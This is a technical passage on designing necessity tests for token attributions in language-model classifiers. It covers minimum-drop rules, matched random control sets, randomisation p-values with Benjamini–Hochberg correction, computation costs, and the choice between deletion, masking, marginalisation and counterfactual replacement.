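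Here $m(\varnothing)_j$ is the probability of the original class on an empty input. The result is limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the invented film review, deleting "superb" and "moving" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.35, a drop of 0.55. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 on an empty input, the null difference is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Deleting the two words then produces 0.55/0.60, or 92 percent, of the drop caused by deleting the whole input.

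Carton and colleagues used this normalisation to investigate differences between classes. They removed the evidence that human annotators had marked and measured the effect on RoBERTa classifiers. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, removing the evidence had more effect when the classifier labelled a claim false than when it labelled it true. Normalisation evened out the scores, which suggests that the classifier leaned towards one answer by default. On film reviews and reading comprehension, differences between classes remained after normalisation, so a default answer couldn't explain them.

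The ratio becomes unstable when the empty input gives nearly the same probability as the full text. One of their classifiers detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicted "no attack" when it received no text. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", removing everything lowered the probability of "no attack" by only 0.029. If deleting "makes sense" caused a drop of 0.015, the normalised score would be 0.52, but an error of 0.005 in that drop would move the score to 0.34 or 0.69. If the model were at least as confident on the empty input as on the full text, the denominator would be zero and the score undefined.

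A safer approach is to set a minimum null difference and call inputs below it untestable. Another option is to average before dividing. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of internal components in logical reasoning, scales its logit differences using averages over its original and altered prompts, to keep scores between 0 and 1. This prevents a few inputs with tiny denominators from dominating the result, but the average can't be used to judge any single input.

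Carton and colleagues also normalise sufficiency, and anyone reusing their formula should check its denominator. They define sufficiency as 1 minus the drop from keeping only the selected set, and the denominator of the normalised score is 1 minus the sufficiency of an empty set. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, print the denominator as 1 minus the sufficiency of the selected set. This is probably a misprint, because it equals zero when every token is kept.

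### Negative drops

ERASER keeps negative drops, which occur when the model becomes more confident without the selected tokens, while Carton and colleagues replace them with zero. Carton and colleagues report similar overall patterns either way, but the replacement can bias a comparison with random sets. If four random sets have drops of −0.05, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, their average is zero. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average to 0.015, so random removal appears to weaken the prediction even though it has no effect on average.

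A necessity test should keep the sign of the drop, and a selected set with a negative drop fails the test. A large negative drop is still worth reporting because it shows that the selected tokens were lowering the prediction's score. Saturation can hide this effect when the drop is measured in probability. If the prediction already has a probability of 0.999, removing a token can raise it by at most 0.001, so a token that strongly opposes the answer looks irrelevant. Measuring the drop in log-odds or as a logit difference avoids this problem.

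The probability can also rise when an experiment keeps only the highest-ranked parts. Jantsch and colleagues did this with the attention heads and neurons of a model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. The probability of the correct name rose above 140 percent of its original value, then fell as they restored components that worked against it. A score expressed as a share of the original probability can therefore exceed 1.

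### Why significance isn't enough

A significance test checks whether chance could explain the difference between the selected and control sets, not whether the difference is large. Suppose selected sets lower the probability by 0.003 on average and control sets by 0.001. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 across inputs, its standard error over 100 inputs is 0.002, and the average gap of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. Over 10,000 inputs the standard error is 0.0002, so the same gap is ten standard errors from zero.

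A larger sample makes the result more certain but doesn't make the model depend more on the selected tokens, so the test still needs a minimum drop.

### Four ways to set the minimum

An invented email classifier shows how much the rule matters. It labels "The server room is flooding, call me before noon" as urgent with a probability of 0.97. An attribution method selects "flooding" and "noon", and deleting them lowers the probability to 0.85. On an empty input, the classifier still gives "urgent" a probability of 0.80. Repeated measurements differ by no more than 0.01.

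| Rule | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | Drop of at least 0.20 | 0.12 | Fail |
| Share of possible drop | At least half of 0.17 | 71 percent | Pass |
| Flipped prediction | Label changes | Still "urgent" | Fail |
| Margin above noise | At least three times 0.01 | 0.12 | Pass |

An absolute minimum is simple and means the same thing for every input, but here even deleting the whole email would fail, because that lowers the probability by only 0.17. The failure therefore reflects the classifier's bias towards "urgent" more than the two words' effect. The result also depends on the scale. In log-odds the drop is 1.74, so the set would pass an absolute minimum of 1.

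Measuring the drop as a share of the possible drop takes the classifier's bias into account, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that the selected words account for most of the email's effect on the prediction. Because that effect may be small, an experimenter who uses this rule should require a minimum null difference, such as 0.10, before testing the input.

Requiring a flip is right if we want to know whether the email would have received a different label. The requirement is hard to meet here because the classifier predicts "urgent" even with no text. It can be too easy to meet when a model starts at 0.51, since almost any edit may flip the label.

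Requiring the drop to exceed noise by some margin is the weakest of the four requirements. It shows only that the drop is real, so a drop of 0.001 could pass if the measurement were very precise. It works better as a lower limit alongside another rule. The margin also has to be set for the measure being used, because the same error in logits changes some probabilities more than others. With two possible labels, lowering the log-odds by 0.5 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, but a probability of 0.999 only to 0.998.

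With results this mixed, an experimenter who chooses the rule after seeing the 0.12 can get either verdict. Without misreporting any numbers, someone promoting the attribution method could require half the possible drop, and a critic could require a flip. The experimenter therefore has to fix the measure, the rule, its value and the treatment of untestable inputs before anyone sees the drops. If no value is obvious, the experimenter can choose one using a separate group of inputs and keep it unchanged for the main test.

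### Cut-offs in published work

There doesn't seem to be a standard minimum drop. Many evaluations don't need one because they only rank attribution methods. Jantsch and colleagues, for example, include random tokens in their comparisons but don't require any particular margin over them. On film reviews, their score for removing tokens was 84.4 for random choices, 79.7 for attention in the last layer and 69.3 for their own method, with lower scores meaning larger falls in probability. These scores don't determine whether attention's 4.7-point lead over random choice is enough to call its tokens necessary.

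One of the flip measures that Chan and colleagues tested has a cut-off. It counts an explanation as faithful only if removing the top token changes the label. This rule is clear, but it rejects most explanations from every method.

Tan and colleagues analyse a failure only if the logit of the wrong token exceeds that of the contrast token by more than 1. They chose this threshold partly because running a model at a different numerical precision can shift logit differences by up to about 0.5, half the threshold. A difference of 1 also makes the wrong token about 2.7 times as probable as the contrast token, which they regard as a meaningful preference.

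This threshold excluded 13.3 percent of the original failures in mathematics, 1.9 percent on IFEval and none on the other two benchmarks, far fewer than the search for a contrast token excluded. The published shares for IFEval are inconsistent, since the exclusions at all stages would leave 13.5 percent of failures, but the paper reports keeping 20.8 percent.

The threshold applies to the full input, before any ablation. It ensures that the model has a clear preference to explain, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much of that preference must disappear when the selected tokens are ablated. A necessity test could use the same two reasons to justify a minimum drop of 1 in the logit difference. A drop of 1 would make the original token about 2.7 times less likely relative to its alternative. If the logit difference started at 1.2, that would remove most of the model's preference, but if it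 started at 8, the original token would still be about 1,100 times as likely as the alternative.

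## Random control sets of matched size

Removing the selected tokens can cause more than the minimum drop just because missing text disrupts the model's prediction. The test therefore also requires that removing them cause a larger drop than removing random control sets of the same size.

### What random deletion does on its own

DeYoung and colleagues included such a comparison in ERASER. They gave every token a random score, deleted the top-scoring tokens at the same five sizes as for the attribution methods, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives comprehensiveness as an AOPC, its average over the set sizes.

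| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, attention scored 0.037 and random deletion scored 0.034, or 92 percent as much, so attention's score is little evidence that the prediction depended on the tokens it picked. On e-SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored 0.437 and random deletion 0.081, so most of LIME's drop came from its choice of tokens.

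A larger drop can also be weaker evidence that the chosen tokens are necessary. Attention's drop of 0.080 on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, is larger than the gradients' drop of 0.059 on FEVER. But random deletion produces a drop of 0.072 on CoS-E and only 0.034 on FEVER, so attention's drop exceeds the random one by 0.008 and the gradients' drop exceeds it by 0.025.

These baselines are averages over a whole dataset, and DeYoung and colleagues report neither their spread nor a significance test, so we can't tell whether attention's lead of 0.003 on FEVER is more than noise, or on how many inputs attention did better than a random choice.

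Dividing the selected drop by the random drop gives a misleading ratio when the random drop is close to zero. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for the neurons that help a classifier recognise AI-written text. They overwrote the selected neurons with average values and did the same to 20 random sets of equal size. For text from one of the six AI models they studied, accuracy fell by 1.06 percentage points with the selected neurons and 0.06 with random ones. The ratio is almost 18, but the classifier's accuracy only fell from 90.5 percent to about 89.4. For the other five models, overwriting the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 points, and overwriting random ones lowered it by at most 0.02. The difference between the two drops, reported alongside the drops themselves, is harder to misread.

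### What to match besides size

The invented film review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and the ending is moving" has 12 eligible words, excluding the first. Six are content words and six are function words such as "is" and "the". Of the 66 possible pairs, 51 contain at least one function word. If "superb" and "moving" have a larger effect than most random pairs, this may only be because content words matter more to a sentiment classifier than function words. Drawing the control pairs from the six content words rules out this explanation.

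Other properties can mislead in the same way.

| Property left unmatched | What a larger drop might then show |
|---|---|
| Eligible positions | Random sets wasted their removals on brackets and commas |
| Word class | Content words matter more than function words |
| Frequency | Rare words matter more than common ones |
| Place in the text | The last sentence matters more than the rest |
| Contiguity | One long gap does more damage than several short ones, or less |
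| Subword count | Losing whole words does more damage than losing fragments |

Each match also narrows the claim. A pass means that the selected words matter more than words picked at random from the whole review, or only more than other content words if the controls are limited to those. The narrower test no longer counts avoiding "is" and "the" in the attribution method's favor. Since that avoidance may be a real merit, it is worth reporting the result with and without the match.

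Exact matches are rare, so experimenters set a tolerance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of units inside language models, matched words in one of its controls to within three characters in length and one unit on the Zipf scale of word frequency. One unit is a factor of ten, so a word that occurs 100 times per million could have a control that occurs anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times per million. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which examines whether the output vectors of a small model encode word categories, groups tokens into bins. It compares each category with random tokens of similar frequency, character length and vector size. The random tokens must also match in whether they begin with a space and in a rough class such as lowercase, digit or punctuation. When a bin is empty, the study uses a looser match. A necessity test that loosens its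 matches in this way should report how often it did so, since the loosest matches will tend to be for the most unusual tokens.

A simpler option than matching is to restrict the whole experiment to one kind of word. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) repeated its comparisons of model representations using only single-token words, and again using only nouns, with consistent results. This removes differences in subword count or word class, but the conclusion then covers only those words.

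Contiguity matters because attribution methods often pick whole phrases, and deleting a phrase like "is superb" leaves one gap in the text, while deleting two separated words leaves two. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), which studies relations between token representations, uses random contiguous blocks of the same shape as one of its comparisons. The equivalent in a necessity test is to choose runs of the same lengths as the selected ones, at random, from elsewhere in the text. This leaves far fewer possible controls, since a text of 200 tokens contains about 2.5 billion sets of five tokens but only 196 runs of five.

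Strict matching can leave little or no data to compare. In the film review, "superb" and "moving" are the only two eligible adjectives, so matching on part of speech leaves no other pair to compare them with. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* required altered prompts to keep exactly the same number of tokens, which left 30 usable pairs for one model and 20 for another with a different tokenizer. It makes more sense to match only the one or two properties that most plausibly offer another explanation for the result, and to choose them before seeing any drops.

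Achara and colleagues use 20 random eligible tokens for each question as controls. These match only the operation and the number of tokens. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that they don't match meaning, position, or whether the token belongs to the question or to the answer options. If tokens in the answer options affect the uncertainty more than tokens in the long patient history above them, a method that always picked a token from the options would beat the average random token without finding anything specific. Drawing the controls from the same part of the prompt as the top-ranked token would test this.

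Experiments on a model's internal parts face the same issue. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. They removed features that respond to one particular token and measured how far that token's logit fell. Removing a strongly active feature changes the model's activations more than removing a weak one, whatever the feature represents, so they chose control features whose average activation was within a factor of two. Removing the selected features still lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers. For input tokens, the nearest equivalent to activation strength is the size of the embedding, because zeroing a large embedding is a bigger edit than zeroing a small one.

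### Drawing from all eligible tokens or only from the rest

Control sets can come from all eligible tokens, including the selected ones, or only from those that the attribution method did not select. If $n$ tokens are eligible and both sets contain $k$, a control drawn from all of them shares on average

$$\frac{k \times k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

tokens with the selected set, because each of its $k$ tokens has a chance of $k/n$ of being a selected one. With two of 12 tokens the expected overlap is 0.33. With 20 of 100 it is 4, and with 50 of 100 it is 25, half the set.

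Excluding the selected tokens from the control sets makes the p-value wrong, even though it stops overlap from pulling the control drops towards the selected drop. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the selected set were just another random draw. Suppose an input has 12 eligible tokens and only one, "not", affects the output. An attribution method that picks two tokens at random will include "not" one time in six. When it does, control sets drawn from the other ten tokens cannot contain "not", so the random pick causes a larger drop than all 50 of them. The method therefore gets the smallest possible p-value about 17 percent of the time, instead of about 2 percent.

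When the controls are drawn from all 12 tokens, about eight of the 50 will also contain "not". These tie with the selected pair, so its p-value is near 0.18, which fairly reflects how easy it was to pick "not" by chance. The p-value and win rate should therefore use controls drawn from all eligible tokens. The average drop for the unselected tokens is still useful for describing how much better the selected ones did.

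When only one token is tested, including it among its own random controls makes little difference. The experiment by Achara and colleagues allows this for the top-ranked token. With $n$ eligible tokens, the token's expected advantage over a random token is $(n-1)/n$ times its expected advantage over the other tokens, an understatement of 1 percent when $n = 100$.

The same formula gives a baseline for agreement between two attribution methods. If each selects 20 of 100 tokens at random, they will share four on average. Blicharz and Grunwald apply this reasoning to neurons. Their selected sets for two of the AI models contained 60 and 52 of 9,216 neurons. The sets had 12 neurons in common, while random sets of those sizes would share 0.34 on average.

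### The ICE randomisation test

Basu and Chakraborty built random baselines into a statistical test for each input. It starts from a score for how much of the prediction survives when the model sees only the selected set $r$:

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

NSR stands for normalised score retention. The model's score for its prediction is $s(x)$ on the full input, $s(r)$ with only the selected tokens, and $s(\varnothing)$ on an empty input. The test has five steps.

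1. Select the top 20 percent of tokens by attribution score and compute their NSR.
2. Draw $M$ random sets of the same size from the same input ($M = 50$ for the decoder models) and compute the NSR of each.
3. Compute the win rate, the share of random sets with a lower NSR than the selected set.
4. Compute the effect size, which is the selected set's NSR minus the average for the random sets, divided by the standard deviation of the random sets.
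5. Count the random sets that score at least as high as the selected set. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{M + 1}$$

The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the selected set as one of the $M+1$ draws. Without them, a selected set that beat all 50 controls would get a p-value of zero, which 50 draws can't justify.

In the paper's example, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.72 when given only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The NSR is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The selected pair beats 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 percent, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as strong faithfulness. The p-value is 5/51, or 0.098, so the pair would fail at the usual 0.05 level. With 50 controls, a set has to beat at least 49 to pass.

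Win rate and effect size can also disagree, because drops often vary widely between control sets. Suppose 45 controls cause a drop of 0.01 and the other five, which contain a crucial word, cause a drop of 0.50. A selected set with a drop of 0.10 has a win rate of 90 percent. But the five large drops raise the controls' average to 0.059 and their standard deviation to 0.147, so the effect size is only 0.28. In the published results, Llama 3.1 with gradients on e-SNLI has a win rate of 97.2 percent and an effect size of 2.50, while Llama 3.2 with attention has a lower win rate of 86.4 percent and a higher effect size of 3.77. When controls barely differ from one another, a selected set with a tiny lead can beat all of them and be many standard deviations above their average, so neither number can replace the minimum drop.

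### Changing it into a test of necessity

NSR measures sufficiency, and so do the main results of Basu and Chakraborty. To test necessity, the experimenter replaces NSR with the drop, both for the selected set and for each random set. The win rate becomes the share of random sets with a smaller drop than the selected set, and $b$ becomes the number with a drop at least as large. Everything else stays the same. Normalisation is unnecessary for this comparison, because within one input it divides every drop by the same number. If the model is more confident on an empty input than on the full text, that number is negative and normalisation reverses the ranking of the sets.

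The change can reverse the conclusion. In the film example, deleting "gorgeous" and "seductive" leaves "a witty movie". If the model still gives "positive" a probability of 0.74, a drop of only 0.04, then the two deleted words are nearly sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

An experiment in the paper's appendix measured necessity and sufficiency at token level on 50 school mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate was 0.77 for necessity and 0.50 for sufficiency. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, it was 0.13 for necessity and 0.57 for sufficiency. Basu and Chakraborty call these results preliminary, and 50 problems are few, but the gaps are too large for a sufficiency result to substitute for a necessity result.

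### What the test found

Basu and Chakraborty applied the sufficiency version to seven decoder models, four English datasets and two attribution methods, a total of 56 configurations. When they deleted the tokens outside the selected set, 18 configurations had a win rate below 50 percent, meaning that a random fifth of the text preserved the prediction better than the top-ranked fifth more often than not. Of these 18, 14 used gradients and four used attention. Their explanation is that gradients often gave the highest score to a function word at the start of the sentence. In three of the paper's four printed examples, the gradient method chose "a" and lost to every random set. Excluding the first token from selection might have raised some of these win rates above 50 percent.

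Nine of the 18 have win rates between 45 and 50 percent, and several of these are hardly worse than chance, including one of 49.6 and one of 49.4. The paper prints 95 percent intervals for five configurations, and these extend roughly 2 to 6 points to each side, so a result of 49.6 percent doesn't show that a method is worse than random. In the colour key of the paper's results chart, "anti-faithful" is the label for win rates below 40 percent, and only two of the 56 are that low. There is good evidence that gradients often do no better than chance, but only in fewer cases is there evidence that they do worse.

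ERASER's raw scores can't reveal such failures without a baseline. Basu and Chakraborty also measured how often the raw score and the win rate lead to different verdicts, using steps of written reasoning instead of tokens. They tested 120 configurations, covering ten models, six tasks and two measures. With cut-offs of 0.5 for the raw score and 55 percent for the win rate, the verdicts differed in 53 configurations, or 44 percent.

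This figure depends heavily on the cut-offs. If each approach passed half the configurations and the verdicts were independent, they would differ in 50 percent of cases. The two approaches could also rank all 120 configurations in the same order and still differ in 44 percent, for example if 30 percent passed the first cut-off and 74 percent passed the second. Some configurations on which the verdicts agree have values such as 0.48 and 0.56, so a small shift in a cut-off would make the verdicts differ. The paper prints only nine of the 120 rows, too few to repeat the count with other cut-offs. A correlation between the two rankings, or the rate of disagreement over a range of cut-offs, would be more informative.

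We should also expect raw scores and win rates to disagree somewhat, because a raw score measures the size of an effect and a win rate measures only how that effect ranks against those of other sets.

The random sets in this test match the selected set only in size. Attention tends to select words like "gorgeous", so part of its success on short film reviews may come from selecting content words rather than function words. Controls that also match the selected set by word class would show how much of its success comes from this.

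### How small a p-value can get

With 50 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or 0.0196. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 random draws and notes that its minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result is significant at 0.05 only if it beats all 20. This works for a single test but causes problems when an experimenter tests hundreds of inputs.

If 500 selected sets were all random, about ten of them would reach 1/51 by luck. Researchers therefore correct for the number of tests. Basu and Chakraborty use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a level of 0.10, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 10 percent. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $j$ at which

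$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{N} \times 0.10$$

All results up to that position count as significant. With 500 inputs, the first p-value would have to be 0.0002 or less to pass at $j=1$, but no p-value can be below 0.0196. The limit on the right reaches 0.0196 only at $j=99$, so the procedure will find either at least 99 significant inputs or none.

Suppose an attribution method found truly necessary tokens on 80 of the 500 inputs, each time beating all 50 controls, and did nothing useful on the rest. Chance might give eight more inputs the minimum p-value of 1/51. The total of 88 is below the 99 needed, so the study would usually report that no input was significant. With fewer than 99 inputs at 1/51, the test can still find significant inputs if at least 197 have a p-value of 2/51 or less.

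This may explain an odd pattern in the paper's BERT results, which used 100 random sets. With 100 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and the procedure can't find any input significant unless it finds at least 50 of the 500 significant. The share of significant inputs is therefore either zero or at least 10 percent. Of the paper's 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, 17 have a rate of exactly zero, and the other three have rates of 11.4, 33.2 and 57.4 percent. A rate of zero can occur even if the selected set beat every control on as many as 49 inputs.

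Using more random sets solves the problem but takes more computation. For one very strong input among 500 to pass on its own, the experimenter needs 4,999 random sets per input. If it is enough for ten strong inputs to pass together, 499 sets per input suffice. The experimenter therefore has to plan the number of inputs, the correction and the number of random sets together. The correction must also account for every attribution method and set size the experimenter tries.

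### Short inputs

Short inputs may have few enough possible sets to test them all. The number of sets of $k$ tokens from $n$ is $\binom{n}{k}$.

| Eligible tokens | Tokens removed | Possible sets | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 66 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 4 | 4,845 | 0.0002 |
| 30 | 6 | 593,775 | 0.000002 |

The p-value is then the share of all possible sets, including the selected one, whose drop is at least as large as the selected set's. There is no need to add 1 to the numerator and denominator, and the result doesn't vary from run to run. In the film review, the selected pair, "superb" and "moving", causes a drop of 0.55. None of the other 65 pairs causes a drop above 0.10, so $p = 1/66 \approx 0.015$.

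Matching quickly reduces this precision. The six content words form only 15 pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.067, which is above 0.05 even for a perfect choice. Drawing 5,000 random pairs won't help, because they will repeat the same 15. In such cases the experimenter can report that the selected pair ranked first of 15 and test for significance across many inputs.

The example from Basu and Chakraborty has this problem too. If its five words are the eligible tokens, they form ten pairs, and about five of the 50 random draws will be the selected pair. These draws tie with the selected pair and count against it. The four draws that scored at least as high as "gorgeous" and "seductive" could all have been copies of that pair.

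### Testing across inputs

Experimenters often want to know whether an attribution method generally finds necessary tokens, not whether it did so in one text. They can then run a single test over all inputs, which avoids most of the multiple-testing problem. For each input, they subtract the average control drop from the selected drop, and then they test whether the mean difference is above zero.

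Subtracting within each input matters because inputs vary widely in how easily their predictions change. Suppose the selected drops on three inputs are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.10, and the average control drops are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.04. The two groups of drops overlap almost completely, but the differences within each input are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.06, so the selected drop is consistently larger.

Achara and colleagues keep each question's top-ranked result paired with its random results when they resample. They draw 100 questions at random from their 100, with repeats allowed, compute the average advantage, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the averages gives an interval of 0.024 to 0.053 for one model and 0.030 to 0.062 for the other. The experiment includes 2,000 random ablations per model, but they come from only 100 questions, so treating them as independent results would make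 the intervals far too narrow.

Questions aren't always independent either. In ERASER's version of MultiRC, each question paired with a candidate answer is a separate input, so many inputs share a passage. The experimenter should then resample whole passages, because an oddity in one passage can affect all its questions.

Win rates can also be tested together. If the selected sets were random, the average win rate would be close to 50 percent, and with 500 independent inputs and 50 controls each, its standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points. An average of 54 percent would then be about three standard errors above chance, even if no single input were significant after correction, but the improvement over chance would be very modest. An average of 60 percent could mean that every selected set does slightly better than chance, or that 60 percent of them beat all their controls and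 40 percent lose to all of them, so a report should include the distribution of win rates as well as the average.

None of this shows that the selected tokens were necessary on a given input. Someone who wants to explain why a model rejected one loan application needs the result for that application, with enough random sets to make its p-value meaningful.

### The cost of controls

Testing one selected set requires two model runs, one on the full input and one on the ablated input. Fifty random controls add 50 more. For 500 inputs, that makes 26,000 runs for each combination of model, attribution method and replacement method. Basu and Chakraborty estimate a 50-fold increase over a single measurement, and used about 200 GPU-hours in total for models of up to 8 billion parameters. They suggest that models above 70 billion parameters will need fewer samples or a rule for stopping early, but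 they haven't tested this.

Two steps reduce computation without changing any result. The same 50 random sets can be reused for every method that selects the same number of tokens from the same pool, because random sets don't depend on the attribution scores. The selected set can also be checked against the minimum drop first. If it doesn't reach the minimum, it fails and there is no need to run its controls.

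When a selected set is tested at the 0.05 level against 50 controls, the experimenter can stop as soon as two controls match or exceed its drop, because the p-value can then be no lower than 3/51, or 0.059. About half the controls will match or exceed the drop of a selected set of average quality, so it will fail after about four runs instead of 50. Only sets whose drop exceeds that of almost every control need all 50 runs. This rule gives the same verdicts as the complete test but not a comparable win rate, so it suits an experimenter who needs only a pass or a failure for each input.

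## What to put in place of the removed tokens

An experimenter who removes a token also has to choose what to put in its place. Suppose a model continues the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with probability 0.90. For simplicity, each word is one token. An attribution method ranks "France" highest, so the test removes that token.

| Replacement method | What the model receives | Later positions | Grammar |
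|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The capital of is | Shift by one | Broken |
| Padding, unknown or mask token | A filler token after "of" | Unchanged | Broken |
| Zero or mean embedding | A vector that matches no word after "of" | Unchanged | Broken |
| Blocked attention | A position after "of" that nothing can read | Unchanged | Broken |
| Input marginalisation | "The capital of Italy is", "The capital of Japan is" and so on, averaged | Unchanged | Mostly intact |
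| Retrieval infill | The capital of slowly is | Unchanged | Usually broken |
| Counterfactual word | The capital of Germany is | Unchanged | Intact |

The word "capital" remains in the prompt every time, so the model may still give "Paris" some probability because it is one of the best-known capitals. How much depends on what replaces the removed tokens.

### Deleting the word or filling its place

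Deleting a word shows whether the model would have given the same output if the user had never typed it, which is usually what someone editing a prompt wants to know. But the resulting drop in the prediction's probability combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of breaking the sentence. Deletion can also leave a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, as when "not bad" becomes "bad".

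Replacing a removed token with a filler keeps every other token in its position. The filler can be a padding token, which normally makes texts equally long so that a model can process them together. It can also be an unknown token, which stands for words outside the vocabulary, or a mask token, which marks the gaps that models like BERT learn to fill. If the model treats the filler as a blank, a drop in the prediction's probability shows that the prediction depends on the removed token. Software usually hides padding from the model, so an experimenter who uses padding as the filler has to make that position visible again. Otherwise the test blocks attention to the position rather than replacing its token.

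Another way to run the same test is to replace the word's embedding with a vector of zeros, called a zero embedding. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) also describes replacing a word with "zero", but there "zero" means token number zero in BERT's vocabulary, which is the padding token and has its own embedding.

A mean embedding is an average over the embeddings of many tokens, and the choice of tokens affects what the test measures. An average over the whole vocabulary carries little information about "France", but an average over country names may still indicate that a country belongs there. In that case, the drop shows whether the prediction depends on which country the prompt names.

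Blocking attention sets the attention weights on a token's position to zero, so the drop shows whether the model needs to read from that position. The experimenter has to block it in every layer, because after the first layer the position of "is" may already hold information about "France". This method needs no replacement token, but blocking itself disrupts the model if the position was an attention sink.

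Some evaluations combine several replacement methods. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages its results over deletion, blocked attention and a mask token. This is risky for a necessity test because a set of tokens can reach the minimum drop on average while reaching it under only one of the three methods. For example, drops of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.00 average 0.20, which would meet a minimum of 0.20.

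### Averaging over possible words

Kim and colleagues objected that a filler can make an unimportant token look important. Their classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.979 for "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, although a comma gives almost no information about whether a film is good.

Their alternative, *input marginalisation*, puts every plausible token in the gap and averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by how likely each token is in that context:

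$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, v)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th token, $y$ is the original prediction and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. BERT supplies the weights. Replacing the comma with "a", which has a weight of 0.009, gives $y$ a probability of 0.977. Replacing it with "not", which has a weight of 0.002, gives 0.457. If the comma has the remaining weight, the average is about 0.978, a drop of 0.001 instead of 0.089.

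A decoder model predicts each token only from the text before it, so it can't supply these weights directly. Shilpika and colleagues obtain them with Bayes' rule:

$$p(v \mid \text{left}, \text{right}) \propto p(v \mid \text{left})\; p(\text{right} \mid \text{left}, v)$$

Suppose that after "The capital of" a model gives "the" a probability of 0.20 and "France" 0.02. The next word in the prompt is "is", which follows "the" with probability 0.0001 and "France" with probability 0.40. Multiplying the two probabilities for each candidate gives 0.00002 for "the" and 0.008 for "France", so "France" gets 400 times the weight of "the". If "France" ends up with a total weight of 0.08, and the other candidates give "Paris" a probability of 0.01 on average, the marginalised probability of "Paris" is about 0.08 and the drop is 0.82.

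The calculation takes a lot of computation because each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary needs its own run. Kim and colleagues found that ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.00001 left 791 candidates on average and hardly changed the scores (their correlation with the full calculation was 0.9999). But 791 candidates in each of two positions make about 626,000 pairs, and a necessity test has to repeat the calculation for every control set. Drawing a few dozen fills at random is more practical, though it adds sampling noise.

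The result also depends on the infilling model that supplies the weights. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and left the classifier unchanged, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. A report should therefore name both the infilling model and the model under test.

### Removing evidence and adding contrary evidence

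Replacing "France" with "Germany" removes the evidence for "Paris" and adds evidence for "Berlin". For example, with a neutral replacement the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.15 and "Berlin" 0.05, while with "Germany" it might give "Paris" 0.01 and "Berlin" 0.92.

| Text after "The capital of" | "Paris" | "Berlin" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.90 | 0.005 | 5.2 |
| Neutral replacement | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
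| Germany | 0.01 | 0.92 | −4.5 |

The probability of "Paris" drops by 0.75 with the neutral replacement and by 0.89 with "Germany", so most of the drop comes from losing "France". The logit difference drops by 9.7 with "Germany", of which 4.1 comes from losing "France" and 5.6 from adding "Germany". A test that uses the logit difference with a contrary word therefore measures the effect of adding the new word at least as much as the effect of removing the old one.

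An irrelevant token can pass the necessity test if its replacement adds evidence against the prediction. For example, replacing the comma in "clearly, great fun" with "not" lowers the classifier's output by 0.522, more than the minimum drop of 0.20 needed to pass.

A replacement can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the rest of the input and cause behaviour that never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024) call this damage *spoofing* in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To reduce it, they replace a component's value with the constant that best preserves the model's outputs on average over a task. A replacement drawn at random can't do better on average than this constant. Neither carries information about the particular input, so any extra damage from the random replacement must come from the value itself.

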